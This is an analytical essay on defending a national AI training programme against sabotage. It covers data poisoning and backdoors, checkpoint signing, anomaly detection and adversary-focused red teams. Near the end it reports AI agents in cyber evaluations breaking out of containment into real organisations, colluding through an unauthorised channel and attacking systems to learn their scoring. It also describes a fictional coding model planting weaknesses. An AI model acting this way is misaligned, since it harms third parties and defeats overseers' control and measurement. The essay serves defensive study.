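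Stuxnet put extra stress on the centrifuges so that more of them would fail. Its earlier version also showed operators readings recorded during normal operation. Langner thinks the attackers avoided a sudden mass failure because Iranian engineers would have worked out the cause fairly easily. Managers at Natanz were convinced that human error was to blame, according to reporting summarised by Aanonsen (2025) in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*. An analysis quoted by Schneier (2013) in *More on Stuxnet* estimates that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack.

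Stuxnet went undetected for years. In 2007 somebody submitted a sample of an early version to a public virus-scanning service, but no antivirus company understood it. Researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010 only because a later version spread by itself and behaved conspicuously. Langner suggests that without the later version, the earlier one might have stayed hidden forever.

Stuxnet's physical effect is less certain. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, from a peak of 8,692. Officials close to the international inspectors put ordinary breakage at up to 10 per cent a year, or up to roughly 220 machines every three months. The losses were therefore unusually high, but the cause could not be identified from their number alone. Albright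 and colleagues doubted that a badly made batch of centrifuges was the cause, partly because the machines had taken so long to fail. However, they could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment Stuxnet targeted.

Meanwhile, the plant's output of enriched uranium rose, although it stayed far below what the machines were designed to produce. Diplomats told CBS News that Iran had replaced the broken machines quickly. Albright's institute later concluded, according to the Iran Times, that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium. Iran probably prevented further damage by shutting down many groups of centrifuges for months, so some of the lost capacity came from its own precautions. American officials estimated that a possible weapon was delayed by eighteen months to two years, but others considered that estimate too high.

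The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *A Cyber Disagreement* (Lindsay and Kello, 2014) that Stuxnet "merely degraded enrichment efficiency" and that secrecy limited what it could attempt. He also points out that Iran had neglected simple precautions, such as replacing default passwords and installing published security fixes. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) reports Ivanka Barzashka's argument that the attack benefited Iran by exposing weaknesses it could then correct, and that Iran later had more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels. That growth does not show that the attack helped, since Iran might have expanded even faster without it.

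Iran could weigh the enriched uranium it produced, whereas a laboratory training a new kind of model has no comparable measure of its output. But Lindsay's point about secrecy probably still applies: a saboteur who needs every fault to look ordinary cannot cause too many.

### From sabotage to subversion

Banerjee and Aarne rank attacks on a model's integrity by sophistication. Sabotage, which only makes the model worse, ranks below subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The simplest kind of subversion is a systematic political bias, which evaluators can find by asking enough questions on sensitive subjects. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The most advanced kind is a secret loyalty, in which the model works for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current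 models can't scheme in this way but may soon be able to.

Sabotage is the most direct way for a rival to delay a programme. But subversion can also cause a long delay once someone discovers it, because the developer has to withdraw the model and re-examine everything it helped to produce. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional scenario, set in 2028, in which a coding model plants weaknesses in software for nine months before its maker notices. Companies then have to rewrite the code because they can't tell which parts are safe.

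States are probably the most likely attackers, followed by insiders, some of whom may work for a state. Terrorist groups could attempt cruder attacks, and an AI system with aims of its own might one day tamper with the training of its successor. Outsiders can tamper with pre-training by planting material on the public internet, but they can't be sure that the developer will collect it or that it will have the intended effect. Most post-training data is private, so tampering with it usually requires an insider, who can also study the filters and design material to get past them.

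*AI Integrity* does not cover bugs that slow down or weaken the training system, although Banerjee and Aarne consider them quite plausible in an intense race between the United States and China. This gap is important for the defender because a planted inefficiency looks like an ordinary engineering mistake and causes delay without requiring the attacker to control what the model learns.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

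Data poisoning means inserting harmful examples into a model's training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that data, which would make large models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this assumption by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving the larger models proportionally more clean text, up to 260 billion tokens (fragments of words). They tried to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

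The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, so adding more clean data is not a dependable defence.

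The largest model tested was small compared with today's leading systems, and the hidden behaviours were simple. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean data weakened one of their backdoors. The poisoned models also worked normally without the trigger. The result is strong evidence that planting a backdoor can take little effort, but not that a few hundred documents could make a large model worse at everything, which would be more useful to a rival seeking delay.

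Filters help less than their accuracy suggests. If a filter removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant

250 / 0.001 = 250,000 documents

Banerjee and Aarne estimate that this would still be only about 0.0003 per cent of the text for a very large model. But a quarter of a million documents are much easier to notice than 250, so the filter is worth having. A stricter filter would also throw away more good text. Filters also struggle with disguised material. In one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne describe, an AI judge failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

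### Records for data and hardware

A provenance record lists where something came from and what has happened to it since. For web pages, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the address and the time of collection. For AI-written text, developers should record which system wrote it, because a compromised model could pass hidden traits to its successor. A log should also cover every filter and conversion applied to the data. Write-once storage protects both the data and the log from later alteration.

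Records of where training data came from and which runs used it cannot show that a document is harmless, since an attacker may have poisoned the original page before anyone collected it. But if engineers later learn that a source was bad, they can use the records to find every training run that used it instead of discarding all their data. Developers can also plant known bad samples to check that their filters still work. If the samples get through, someone may have tampered with the filter.

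Hardware needs a similar history covering its manufacture, shipping, installation and repair, and the version of the low-level software on each device. Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had sabotaged Turkish-made power equipment at the Natanz pilot plant, and Iran may have obtained some of the site's control equipment by smuggling. A country that buys AI chips through unofficial dealers to avoid export controls faces a comparable risk, because it cannot easily check who handled them. Any buyer can reduce the risk by testing equipment on arrival and by assigning deliveries to sites at random, so that a saboteur can't be sure a doctored part will reach an important machine.

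### Signed code and checkpoints

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different hash. A digital signature links the hash to the holder of a secret key. If engineers sign each checkpoint when they save it, they can later confirm that nobody has replaced it. The same method protects the training code and the shared libraries it uses, and lets an operator check that the model serving customers is the one the company approved.

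A signature proves only that a model file has not changed since someone signed it, so it does not reveal earlier damage. Attackers can also steal keys. According to Langner, the later version of Stuxnet used stolen digital certificates to pose as legitimate software. Signing keys therefore belong in separate hardware that the training machines cannot read. During training the weights change at every step, so there is no approved version to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording the weights, gradients, settings and data at each step, but acknowledge that nobody yet has a practical way to store so much.

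A simpler precaution is to keep some old checkpoints instead of only the last three. A programme could keep one signed copy a week, though this would take more storage. If engineers have a test that reveals the damage, they could then find the week it began by testing the middle copy and repeatedly halving the remaining period. This would take about five tests for a six-month run with 26 weekly copies.

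### Approval by two people

Requiring two people to approve changes to datasets, filters, training code and released models prevents tampering by one insider or with one stolen password. If one engineer in 200 works for a rival and the system assigns reviewers at random, a saboteur's change has about a one in 200 chance of reaching an accomplice. A saboteur who can choose the reviewer may be able to guarantee approval by picking an accomplice.

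An honest reviewer can still miss a subtle fault or approve a change without reading it. Senior managers may be able to override the two-approval rule, which is why Banerjee and Aarne consider executives a particular risk. If the same AI model writes a code change and reviews it, a single compromised model can supply both approvals, so at least one should come from a person or from a system of different origin.

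### Vetting staff

Gekker and colleagues list staff vetting adapted to sensitive AI work as a priority. Vetting should cover contractors and support staff as well as the people who design models. Contractors often supply fine-tuning data, and Souly and colleagues note that an adversary could infiltrate a contractor's workforce. Cleaners, electricians and repair technicians may also have access that few researchers have.

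Vetting doesn't prevent an honest employee from helping an attacker by mistake. The Natanz control systems had no internet connection, so staff may have brought Stuxnet in on removable drives without knowing it. Limits on personal devices and on what each account can change would protect against both careless and disloyal staff. Separating the teams that build different data filters prevents any one member from understanding the whole system, but Banerjee and Aarne warn that it also slows the work and may produce worse filters. A programme should also avoid punishing people for every unexplained fault, because engineers who expect blame may hide anomalies that security staff need to see.

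### Recomputing samples of the work

An independent team can take a saved checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training with the same data and settings, and compare the result with the original. Repeating the whole run would double its cost, but the team can choose stretches at random. If someone has tampered with a fraction *f* of the stretches and the team checks *n* of them, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

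If 1 per cent of the stretches of training have been tampered with, checking 100 at random gives a 63 per cent chance of catching it, and checking 300 gives a 95 per cent chance. If only one stretch in 1,000 has been tampered with, checking 300 gives a 26 per cent chance. Random checks are therefore good at finding repeated interference but may miss a single intervention.

Two runs of the same computation can give different results even when no one has tampered with them. Computers round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Over many steps these differences grow. Engineers can force every operation into a fixed order, usually with some loss of speed, or they can accept small differences, but an attacker could then hide tampering within that margin. Banerjee and Aarne call for more research into training runs that outsiders can reproduce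 exactly.

A computation repeated to check for tampering has to run on different machines and, ideally, use independently written software, or it may reproduce the same fault. Repeating the computation cannot detect poisoned data, because a correct computation on poisoned data gives the same poisoned result each time.

### Comparing the run with its expected curve

Engineers track the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, and expect it to fall along a fairly smooth curve, which they can estimate in advance by training smaller models. Banerjee and Aarne note that adding random noise to the weights makes the loss rise sharply, so engineers who save the loss with each checkpoint will easily see the increase.

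Slow degradation is harder to see, although a small gap can represent a large waste. Suppose 1.60 of the loss is unavoidable and the rest halves each time the computing power increases a hundredfold. A run that should finish at 1.80 finishes at 1.81. The avoidable part is then 0.21 instead of 0.20, and

effective computing power = (0.21 / 0.20)^(−ln 100 / ln 2) ≈ 0.72

More than a quarter of the computing power has been wasted, but if the forecast is accurate only to within 0.02, nobody will have reason to investigate. Forecasts are much more precise for a familiar design with many earlier runs than for a new one, so the most innovative projects are also the easiest to sabotage unnoticed. A programme can partly compensate by regularly running a small standard model on the same machines and code, because the new design cannot be the cause if that model's results get worse.

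Training curves do not reveal a backdoor that affects a tiny share of the data. To find one, developers have to test the model itself by asking it questions or examining its weights. IFP, an American policy institute, states that tampering can be "difficult to impossible to detect" at any stage, and that there are no known strategies against hidden triggers. It cites 2024 research in which behaviours set off by such triggers survived standard safety training. IFP is asking for 250 million dollars to work on the problem, so it has reason to stress the difficulty. Banerjee and Aarne are somewhat more hopeful about examining the weights, but agree that questions alone are unlikely to find a well-hidden backdoor. They therefore recommend treating even a tested model as possibly compromised by isolating it, limiting what it can do, recording its actions, and having models from other developers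 check its work.

### A baseline of ordinary faults

A programme has to know the usual number of faults to recognise an unusual one. Meta attributed 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions in its 54-day Llama 3 run to faulty GPUs, 72 to GPU memory and 54 to software bugs. At the same failure rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every half hour. Newer chips and software fail in different ways, so each programme needs its own figures, broken down by type of machine and software version.

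A good baseline for interruptions limits what a hidden attacker can achieve. If a training run is expected to have 419 interruptions in 54 days and faults occur independently, chance alone will usually move the total by up to about 40 in either direction. A saboteur could add 30 without the total looking strange, but at ten minutes each, they would waste only five hours. To cause a serious delay this way, the attacker would have to push the total well beyond the normal range. A patient saboteur has more scope with errors that don't interrupt the run.

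Such errors also occur naturally, as silent data corruption. A chip that is ageing or has a manufacturing flaw returns a wrong answer without reporting a fault, sometimes only at a particular temperature or for a particular calculation. In training, the wrong answer enters the average gradient used to update every copy of the model. If 999 groups of GPUs each produce a gradient of 0.01 and one produces 10, the average is 0.02, twice what it should be. Software can easily reject a value as extreme as 10. A value of 0.02 from the faulty group would barely change the average at any one step, but a chip that always errs in the same direction could push the model off course over thousands of steps.

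Meta attributed six of its 419 interruptions to silent data corruption, a count that leaves out any cases nobody noticed. According to Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models, its system immediately repeated any training step with suspicious results, or about 0.25 per cent of steps. Only 6 per cent of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption. The rest were false alarms, even though Google was looking for a known and fairly common problem.

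### Telling sabotage from failure

Engineers can narrow down the source of a fault by changing one thing at a time. If they move the job to other machines and the fault disappears, the original hardware is the likely cause. If the fault occurs only with a particular version of the software, they can return to an earlier one, and if it occurs only with a particular batch of data, they can remove that batch. These tests don't show whether the fault was deliberate, because someone may have tampered with a chip and a software bug may be an honest mistake, so people still have to investigate how it got there.

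The timing of a fault can help show whether it was sabotage. A fault that starts just after an unexplained login or an unreviewed change deserves more attention than one that starts during a heatwave. So does a fault that returns after engineers have replaced the suspect part, or one that coincides with missing logs. Several unrelated failures at the most valuable stage of a project would also be suspicious, although heavier use of the machines at that stage may be the cause. Identifying a culprit requires other evidence.

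### Why most alarms are false, and what another check adds

Suppose that 1,000 anomalies include one true attack. A detection system catches 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of ordinary faults. It will flag about 20 of the 999 innocent anomalies, so

chance that a flagged anomaly is an attack = 0.9 / (0.9 + 999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.04

The system is still useful because it narrows 1,000 interruptions to about 21 that need investigation. A training run with Meta's fault rate would take about four months to produce 1,000 interruptions, so investigators would have roughly five flagged cases a month. But if managers stopped training at every flag, 24 stops in 25 would be for false alarms, and the stops would cause much of the delay the attacker wanted.

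A second check helps greatly if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. The table assumes that it has the same accuracy.

| When investigators treat an anomaly as a probable attack | Attacks caught | False alarms per 1,000 anomalies | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags it | 90% | 20 | 4% |
| Either of two independent checks flags it | 99% | 40 | 2% |
| Both independent checks flag it | 81% | 0.4 | 67% |
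| Both flag it, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 81% | 10 | 7.5% |

Requiring both checks to raise a flag before sounding an alarm increases the chance that the alarm is real from 4 to 67 per cent, but also increases the share of attacks missed from 10 to 19 per cent. A programme could respond in stages. If either check raised a flag, engineers might save a protected copy and recompute the suspicious stretch while training continued. They would stop the run only if both checks raised a flag or the recomputation failed.

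Using two checks loses most of its benefit if they share a weakness. Two monitoring programs that read the same falsified sensor will give the same wrong answer. At Natanz, the control-room readings could look normal during an attack, but Langner suggests that experienced staff might have heard the centrifuges slow down and speed up if they had removed their ear protection. For an AI data centre, a similarly independent check might be a power meter that the training software can't alter, or having people who had no part in the original run redo computations at another site.

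The share of anomalies that are attacks matters as much as the accuracy of the checks. If only one anomaly in 10,000 is an attack, an anomaly flagged by both independent checks is an attack only about 17 per cent of the time. Outside information can raise the odds. If a warning from another laboratory about a compromised software library raised them to one in 50 for anomalies involving that library, a flag from a single check would be right nearly half the time. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports as their second most important priority.

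## Testing the programme with adversary-focused red teams

A programme may have spare transformers, signed checkpoints and independent monitors without anyone knowing whether they would stop a competent saboteur. Its engineers designed these defences against the attacks they had thought of. A red team plays the part of a particular adversary and looks for ways to attack the working programme that the engineers missed. It tests guards, engineers, software and locks, unlike the Two Moonshots exercise, which tested the judgement of people advising a president.

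### How a red team differs from other tests

An audit compares a company with a list of requirements. The auditor can confirm that two people must approve every change to the training code, but may never learn that reviewers approve most changes without reading them. Gekker and colleagues want AI security audits to test what companies do rather than what they promise in their documents, and they warn that organisations tend to optimise whatever an audit measures. A vulnerability scan is narrower still, because it only searches the machines for known flaws. It is easy enough to run every night, but it can't show whether an intruder could combine three minor flaws with a borrowed badge.

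In AI, "red-teaming" often means trying prompts until a model produces something its maker has forbidden, but a rival who wants to delay a training run may not use prompts. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that testers should examine the whole system around the model, and that much of the current work does not imitate a realistic adversary. For example, some researchers measure how often they can trick a model into revealing dangerous information but don't check whether an attacker could find the same information through a web search.

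An adversary-focused red team starts with a particular adversary's goal and looks for the easiest way to achieve it with that adversary's money, skill and patience. Patience is the hardest of these to imitate, because an intelligence service can wait a year for the right employee to change jobs, while a red team with two weeks will take the quickest route in.

### RAND's attacker categories and security levels

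*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale. It classifies individual operations by "operational capacity" (OC), so the same state can appear in more than one category.

| Category | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
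| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups; also disloyal employees, who have less money but more access |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

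RAND estimates that the leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. It matches each category with a security level (SL). A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 operation. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying that a developer "could plausibly" claim to stop most OC5 operations. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

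External testing begins at SL2. At SL3 the company needs a well-funded, elite outside team with access to its designs and code, which must also test what a disloyal insider could do. At SL4 the team also needs people with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first set of 43 controls, aims to reach it in 2028 or 2029. But the experts RAND consulted disagreed about what the higher levels require. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore best read as informed opinion about defences that few people outside government have seen tested.

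*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five attacker categories and adds a second set of security levels. RAND's original levels become weight security levels, and the new insight security levels cover the methods and know-how behind a model. A company might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. A company at level 4 for methods would run a separate red-team exercise for each compartment, a closed group of staff and systems that holds a particular secret.

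Both reports deal with theft rather than sabotage. The attacker categories still apply, because 100 skilled people with a year to work can do either. The security levels are a less reliable guide to protection against sabotage. Many measures that stop a thief also stop a saboteur, but at SL5 RAND puts secrecy so far ahead of availability that engineers are forbidden to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. That rule could lengthen recovery after an attack, so a defender worried about delay has to measure recovery time directly instead of inferring it from a security level.

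### Proposals for elite AI red-teaming

Commercial red teams can imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, but no commercial service can fully simulate OC5, according to the fourth chapter of the agenda by Gekker and colleagues. They propose a specification for each category that would state the team's size and skills, how long it works, what access it starts with and what it may do. Each specification would also state the investment in person-years and money, because a company could otherwise fund a token exercise and say it has complied. The tests would cover sabotage of critical computing jobs as well as theft, and their targets would include training data, checkpoints and the company's internal AI tools.

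To imitate an OC5 adversary, the company would give the red team things a state could obtain for itself, such as an employee's credentials, entry to the building and detailed knowledge of the systems. Approved teams would earn more for finding serious weaknesses than for finishing quickly.

Red-team specifications came second for cost-effectiveness in the expert ranking but did not make the top ten for importance. Fourteen people at a workshop scored the importance of each proposal, and seven others judged how difficult it would be. The cost-effectiveness score combined importance with the effort required and how much others were already doing. The participants apparently saw these specifications as a fairly easy improvement that the field had neglected, but not its greatest need. Small differences in rank mean little because so few people did the scoring.

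Three of the authors, including Gekker, work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI laboratories and governments, and two of them hold shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses this, and RAND had it reviewed by people with no financial interest in the recommendations. One of the shareholders, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, so the scale and the proposal to test against it are not fully independent. The statement that nobody sells a true OC5 test is more credible because it applies to Irregular's own product, but it also supports spending more on such products.

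### Designing an exercise

Suppose a government wants to know whether a rival could delay its leading training run by several months without being discovered. The planners first choose the adversary, for instance an OC4 operation, and then write down its aim, because the aim determines what counts as success. A team told to steal the weights has to get a large file out of the building, while a team told to cause a hidden delay need not take anything out, but fails if it stops the whole site for a day and everyone notices.

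Few exercises can keep 100 people working for a year. Planners can save time by starting the team partway through the operation, for example with an ordinary employee's account, on the assumption that a patient adversary would eventually get one. The final record should list which results depended on this help. If the defence failed only because the team began with an administrator's password, the company needs to know how hard that password would be to obtain.

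The red team must not cause the harm it is testing for. On a live training run, it can leave a harmless marker where a saboteur would make a damaging change. It should use a copy of the system, or a paper exercise, for any test that might spoil the model, destroy chips or injure someone. Written rules should list the systems that are off limits and the people who can stop the exercise at any hour.

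A neutral referee enforces the rules and logs everything the red team does. When the defenders find something suspicious, the referee can check the log and tell them whether it came from the red team or a real intruder. The referee should not report to the head of security, who has an interest in a good result, or to the red team, which has an interest in a dramatic one. A small control group inside the company also has to know about the exercise, but most of the defenders should not.

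The exercise should follow the programme's dependency map across company boundaries. In the invented programme described earlier, a test confined to the laboratory's own network would have missed the firm whose cooling software ran all four sites. Suppliers have to give permission, and some will refuse because a test could disturb their other customers. If a supplier refuses, the referee can declare that the adversary controls it and continue the exercise from there.

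The exercise should test staff too. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consistently treated human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and careless talk, as the most serious threat to research secrets. A red team can't offer real bribes or make real threats, but a volunteer can play a disloyal engineer and see how much damage one account could do. Managers should agree beforehand not to punish anyone the team deceives.

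### Scoring, fixing and retesting

In an invented exercise, a red team marks a hidden change to a training run that uses 60 per cent of the programme's computing power. After 12 weeks nobody has noticed. The referee then tells the defenders that something is wrong, but not what. They need five weeks to find the cause and two to restore a clean copy:

loss = 0.6 × (12 + 5 + 2) = 11.4 weeks of full capacity

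After the company improves its checks, the red team tries a different change, because repeating the first one would only test whether the defenders remembered it.

| Measure | First exercise | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Time before anyone noticed | more than 12 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Time to find the cause | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Time to restore a clean copy | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Share of capacity affected | 60% | 60% |
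| Loss, in weeks of full capacity | more than 11.4 | 3.6 |
| False alarms during the exercise | 2 | 6 |

The figure for the first exercise is only a minimum, because the exercise ended before the defenders noticed anything. Recording the detection time as 12 weeks would hide that failure, which is the most important result. In the earlier worked example, the attacker broke even at a delay of about 8.3 months, or 36 weeks. The change in the first exercise would have had to stay hidden for about a year to cause that much delay, and the exercise cannot rule that out.

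False alarms need their own row because defenders can shorten their detection time by suspecting everything. The referee can measure false alarms better by including some weeks in which the red team does nothing and some faults with innocent causes.

Gekker and colleagues suggest example deadlines of two weeks to fix an urgent weakness and four weeks for a high-priority one, followed by a test of the repair. They also want rules for deciding when a patch is not enough and the company has to redesign the system. Weaknesses that the red team found but could not exploit also belong on the list, since a better-funded adversary might succeed.

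### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The United States has long run tests of this kind at its nuclear power plants. Under the system used in 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave each plant a "force-on-force" inspection every three years. Inspectors first studied the site and rehearsed attacks on a model of it. With help from serving members of US Special Operations Command, they then designed attacks on its likely weak points. A mock adversary force carried these out with simulated weapons and tried to reach enough safety equipment for a real attacker to cause a release of radiation. A second shift of guards defended against the mock attack while the normal shift continued to protect the plant.

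The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives results for 33 exercises in 2025, including those at one nuclear fuel facility. The defence was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. A marginal result means that the attackers disabled some, but not all, of the equipment they needed to disable. A fourth grade, indeterminate, covers exercises spoiled by an anomaly, for instance when guards won by using methods outside the site's plan. The AI programme could give the same grade when a defender learns of a test by accident, so that a spoiled exercise doesn't count as a pass.

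Between 2018 and 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, never more than two a year, and all led to findings of "very low" significance. The details are not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether that rating was too lenient. Cybersecurity inspections, which joined the routine programme only in 2022, produced 41 of the 61 findings at power plants in 2025, compared with five from force-on-force inspections. The NRC expects the number of cybersecurity findings to fall as plants gain experience. AI companies are newer to threats from states, so their first tests should also produce many findings.

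After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC plans to observe a single exercise that each plant runs for itself. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), the physicist Edwin Lyman calls this "akin to a professional wrestling match" and objects to the conflict of interest. The organisation has long criticised the nuclear industry, but the objection is sound. An operator can usefully organise its own exercise if outsiders supply the adversary and the referee, but a good result is much weaker evidence of security if the operator supplies both.

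### Threat-led tests of banks

Banks offer a closer comparison for cyberattacks. The Bank of England introduced its CBEST scheme in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. In both, intelligence specialists first study which adversaries threaten a particular bank and how they operate. Red-teamers then use these findings to test the bank's live systems, and only a few of its staff know that the test is happening.

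European Union law now requires the most important financial firms to undergo a red-team test, generally every three years, with an active phase of at least 12 weeks. If the red team gets stuck, the bank's control group can give it a "leg-up", such as a working account, so that the test also covers the later defences. Several banks that depend on the same supplier can test it together, an arrangement that would suit AI companies that share a cloud provider.

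Results for individual banks are confidential, but the Bank of England publishes recurring themes. These are often basic weaknesses such as weak control of passwords and access, unpatched software and poor detection. The themes show that the tests find real problems in firms that spend heavily on security, but not whether tested banks suffer fewer serious attacks afterwards. The leaders of an AI programme would most want to know that before paying for a test.

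### What CISA's red teams found

In a February 2023 advisory, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described a red-team test of a large infrastructure organisation with several sites. The organisation had mature defences, but it never detected the red team, even when the team deliberately tried to provoke a response. An extra login check still kept the team out of one of the sensitive systems it targeted, so the organisation's preventive measures worked better than its monitoring.

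CISA tested a federal agency without notice in 2023 and went undetected for about five months. During that time it told a few trusted contacts at the agency about an unpatched server it had used to get in. The agency took more than two weeks to install the available fix and did not investigate the server thoroughly enough to discover the intrusion.

These tests show that an intrusion into a government network can realistically take five months to detect. In the invented exercise above, a 12-week limit would have ended the test long before that. The tests cannot show how often organisations miss an intruder, because CISA chooses which cases to publish and probably prefers instructive failures.

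### How tests mislead

Narrowing a red team's scope is the easiest way to get a reassuring result. Nuclear plants defend against a government-defined set of adversary characteristics, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a plant could stop an attacker outside that definition. An AI company might exclude its live training run from testing because a mistake there would be expensive, but a saboteur would target the run for the same reason. Running only a few tests can also mislead, because a defence that fails one time in three has a 44 per cent chance of passing two exercises in a row.

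Defenders perform better when they know an attack is coming. Guards in a nuclear exercise know this because a separate shift is protecting the plant. Sometimes they also learn details of the attack in advance. In 2004 the US Department of Energy's inspector general reported that guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee had seen simulations of the planned attacks before a 2003 exercise. Warning does less harm when the purpose is training, and Gekker and colleagues recommend some exercises in which attackers and defenders work together and share findings as they go. But detection times from these exercises don't show how quickly defenders would detect a real attack.

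Planners also tend to imagine an adversary like themselves. Scenarios written with American special forces will probably resemble American special operations, whereas a foreign service might recruit a technician and wait several years. In Millennium Challenge, a large American war game in 2002, the commander of the opposing side sent messages by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, then "sank" 16 of their ships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do next. Partial remedies include using separate intelligence specialists, as the banking schemes do, and appointing a referee whom the organisers can't overrule. A programme could also hire a second team with a different background and compare the routes the two teams choose.

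The most wasteful failure is to leave the weaknesses that a red team finds unfixed. In a case that CISA published in November 2024, its red team entered an infrastructure organisation through an access point left behind by an earlier security test. The organisation's leaders had also given low priority to a weakness that their own security staff had identified, because they misjudged how likely an attacker was to use it and how much damage that would do. An unfixed weakness is more dangerous after the test than before, because someone could steal the written description of it. The referee should therefore confirm that the team has removed its tools and that the company protects the results as carefully as its model weights.

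### Containing the test

Red teams increasingly use AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Agents can test more systems than people can, but they can also reach systems outside the exercise. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The evaluations dated back to April. Harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems.

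OpenAI had a larger failure in the same month, when agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack.

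Instructing the agents to stay within the exercise is therefore not enough to contain them, and neither is a setting that is assumed to be correct but hasn't been checked. Before the agents start, a separate team should try to reach the outside world from the test network and confirm that it can't. The referee needs a record of outgoing traffic that the agents cannot alter, and a way to cut the connection without their cooperation. Outside organisations need a telephone number that reaches someone with the authority to cut the connection.

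METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. The scoring system and the referee's log should therefore be on separate machines that the agents under test cannot reach. Otherwise an agent might raise its score by interfering with the measurement, and the company would draw the wrong conclusion about its defences.

Escapes can cause the kind of delay that the exercise is meant to prevent. After its incidents, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. The consequences could be worse if agents testing a national AI programme reached a company in a rival country. That country's government would see an intrusion from a competitor's laboratory and have little reason to believe it was an accident. Planners can reduce this danger by agreeing in advance who would contact the foreign government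 and which parts of the referee's log they could show it.

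## What resilience costs in speed, compute and money

Protecting an AI programme also slows it down. Encryption uses machine time, spare sites use money that could have bought more chips, and waiting for a second approval takes time researchers could have spent on experiments. A defence is worth having only if the time, compute and money it uses are worth less than the loss it is likely to prevent, so the defender has to express both in the same unit.

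### Comparing a defence with the loss it prevents

Months of full capacity, the unit in the dependency map, work well here. Let *a* be the chance of a particular attack in a year, *L₀* the loss it would cause without the defence, and *L₁* the loss with it. The defence pays if

yearly cost < a × (L₀ − L₁)

Dividing the yearly cost of resilience by the loss it would avoid in an attack gives the break-even yearly chance of attack. Officials who can't agree on the chance of an attack may still agree on whether it is above or below that figure.

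In the invented programme with four sites, a spare transformer cut the loss from an attack on the shared substation from 8.4 months to 1.4. Suppose that the programme spends 1 billion dollars a month, and that the transformer costs 20 million, including storage, and lasts ten years. It then costs 2 million dollars a year, or 0.002 months of full capacity:

break-even chance = 0.002 / 7 ≈ 0.03 per cent a year

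Suppose that encrypting the training run slows it by 10 per cent, or 1.2 months a year, and would prevent a hidden attack that would delay the programme by eight months. Encryption then saves time on average only if the chance of such an attack is above 1.2 / 8, or 15 per cent a year. On these figures, a government should accept the encryption only if it expects an attack within a few years, whereas almost any government that worries about sabotage should buy the transformer.

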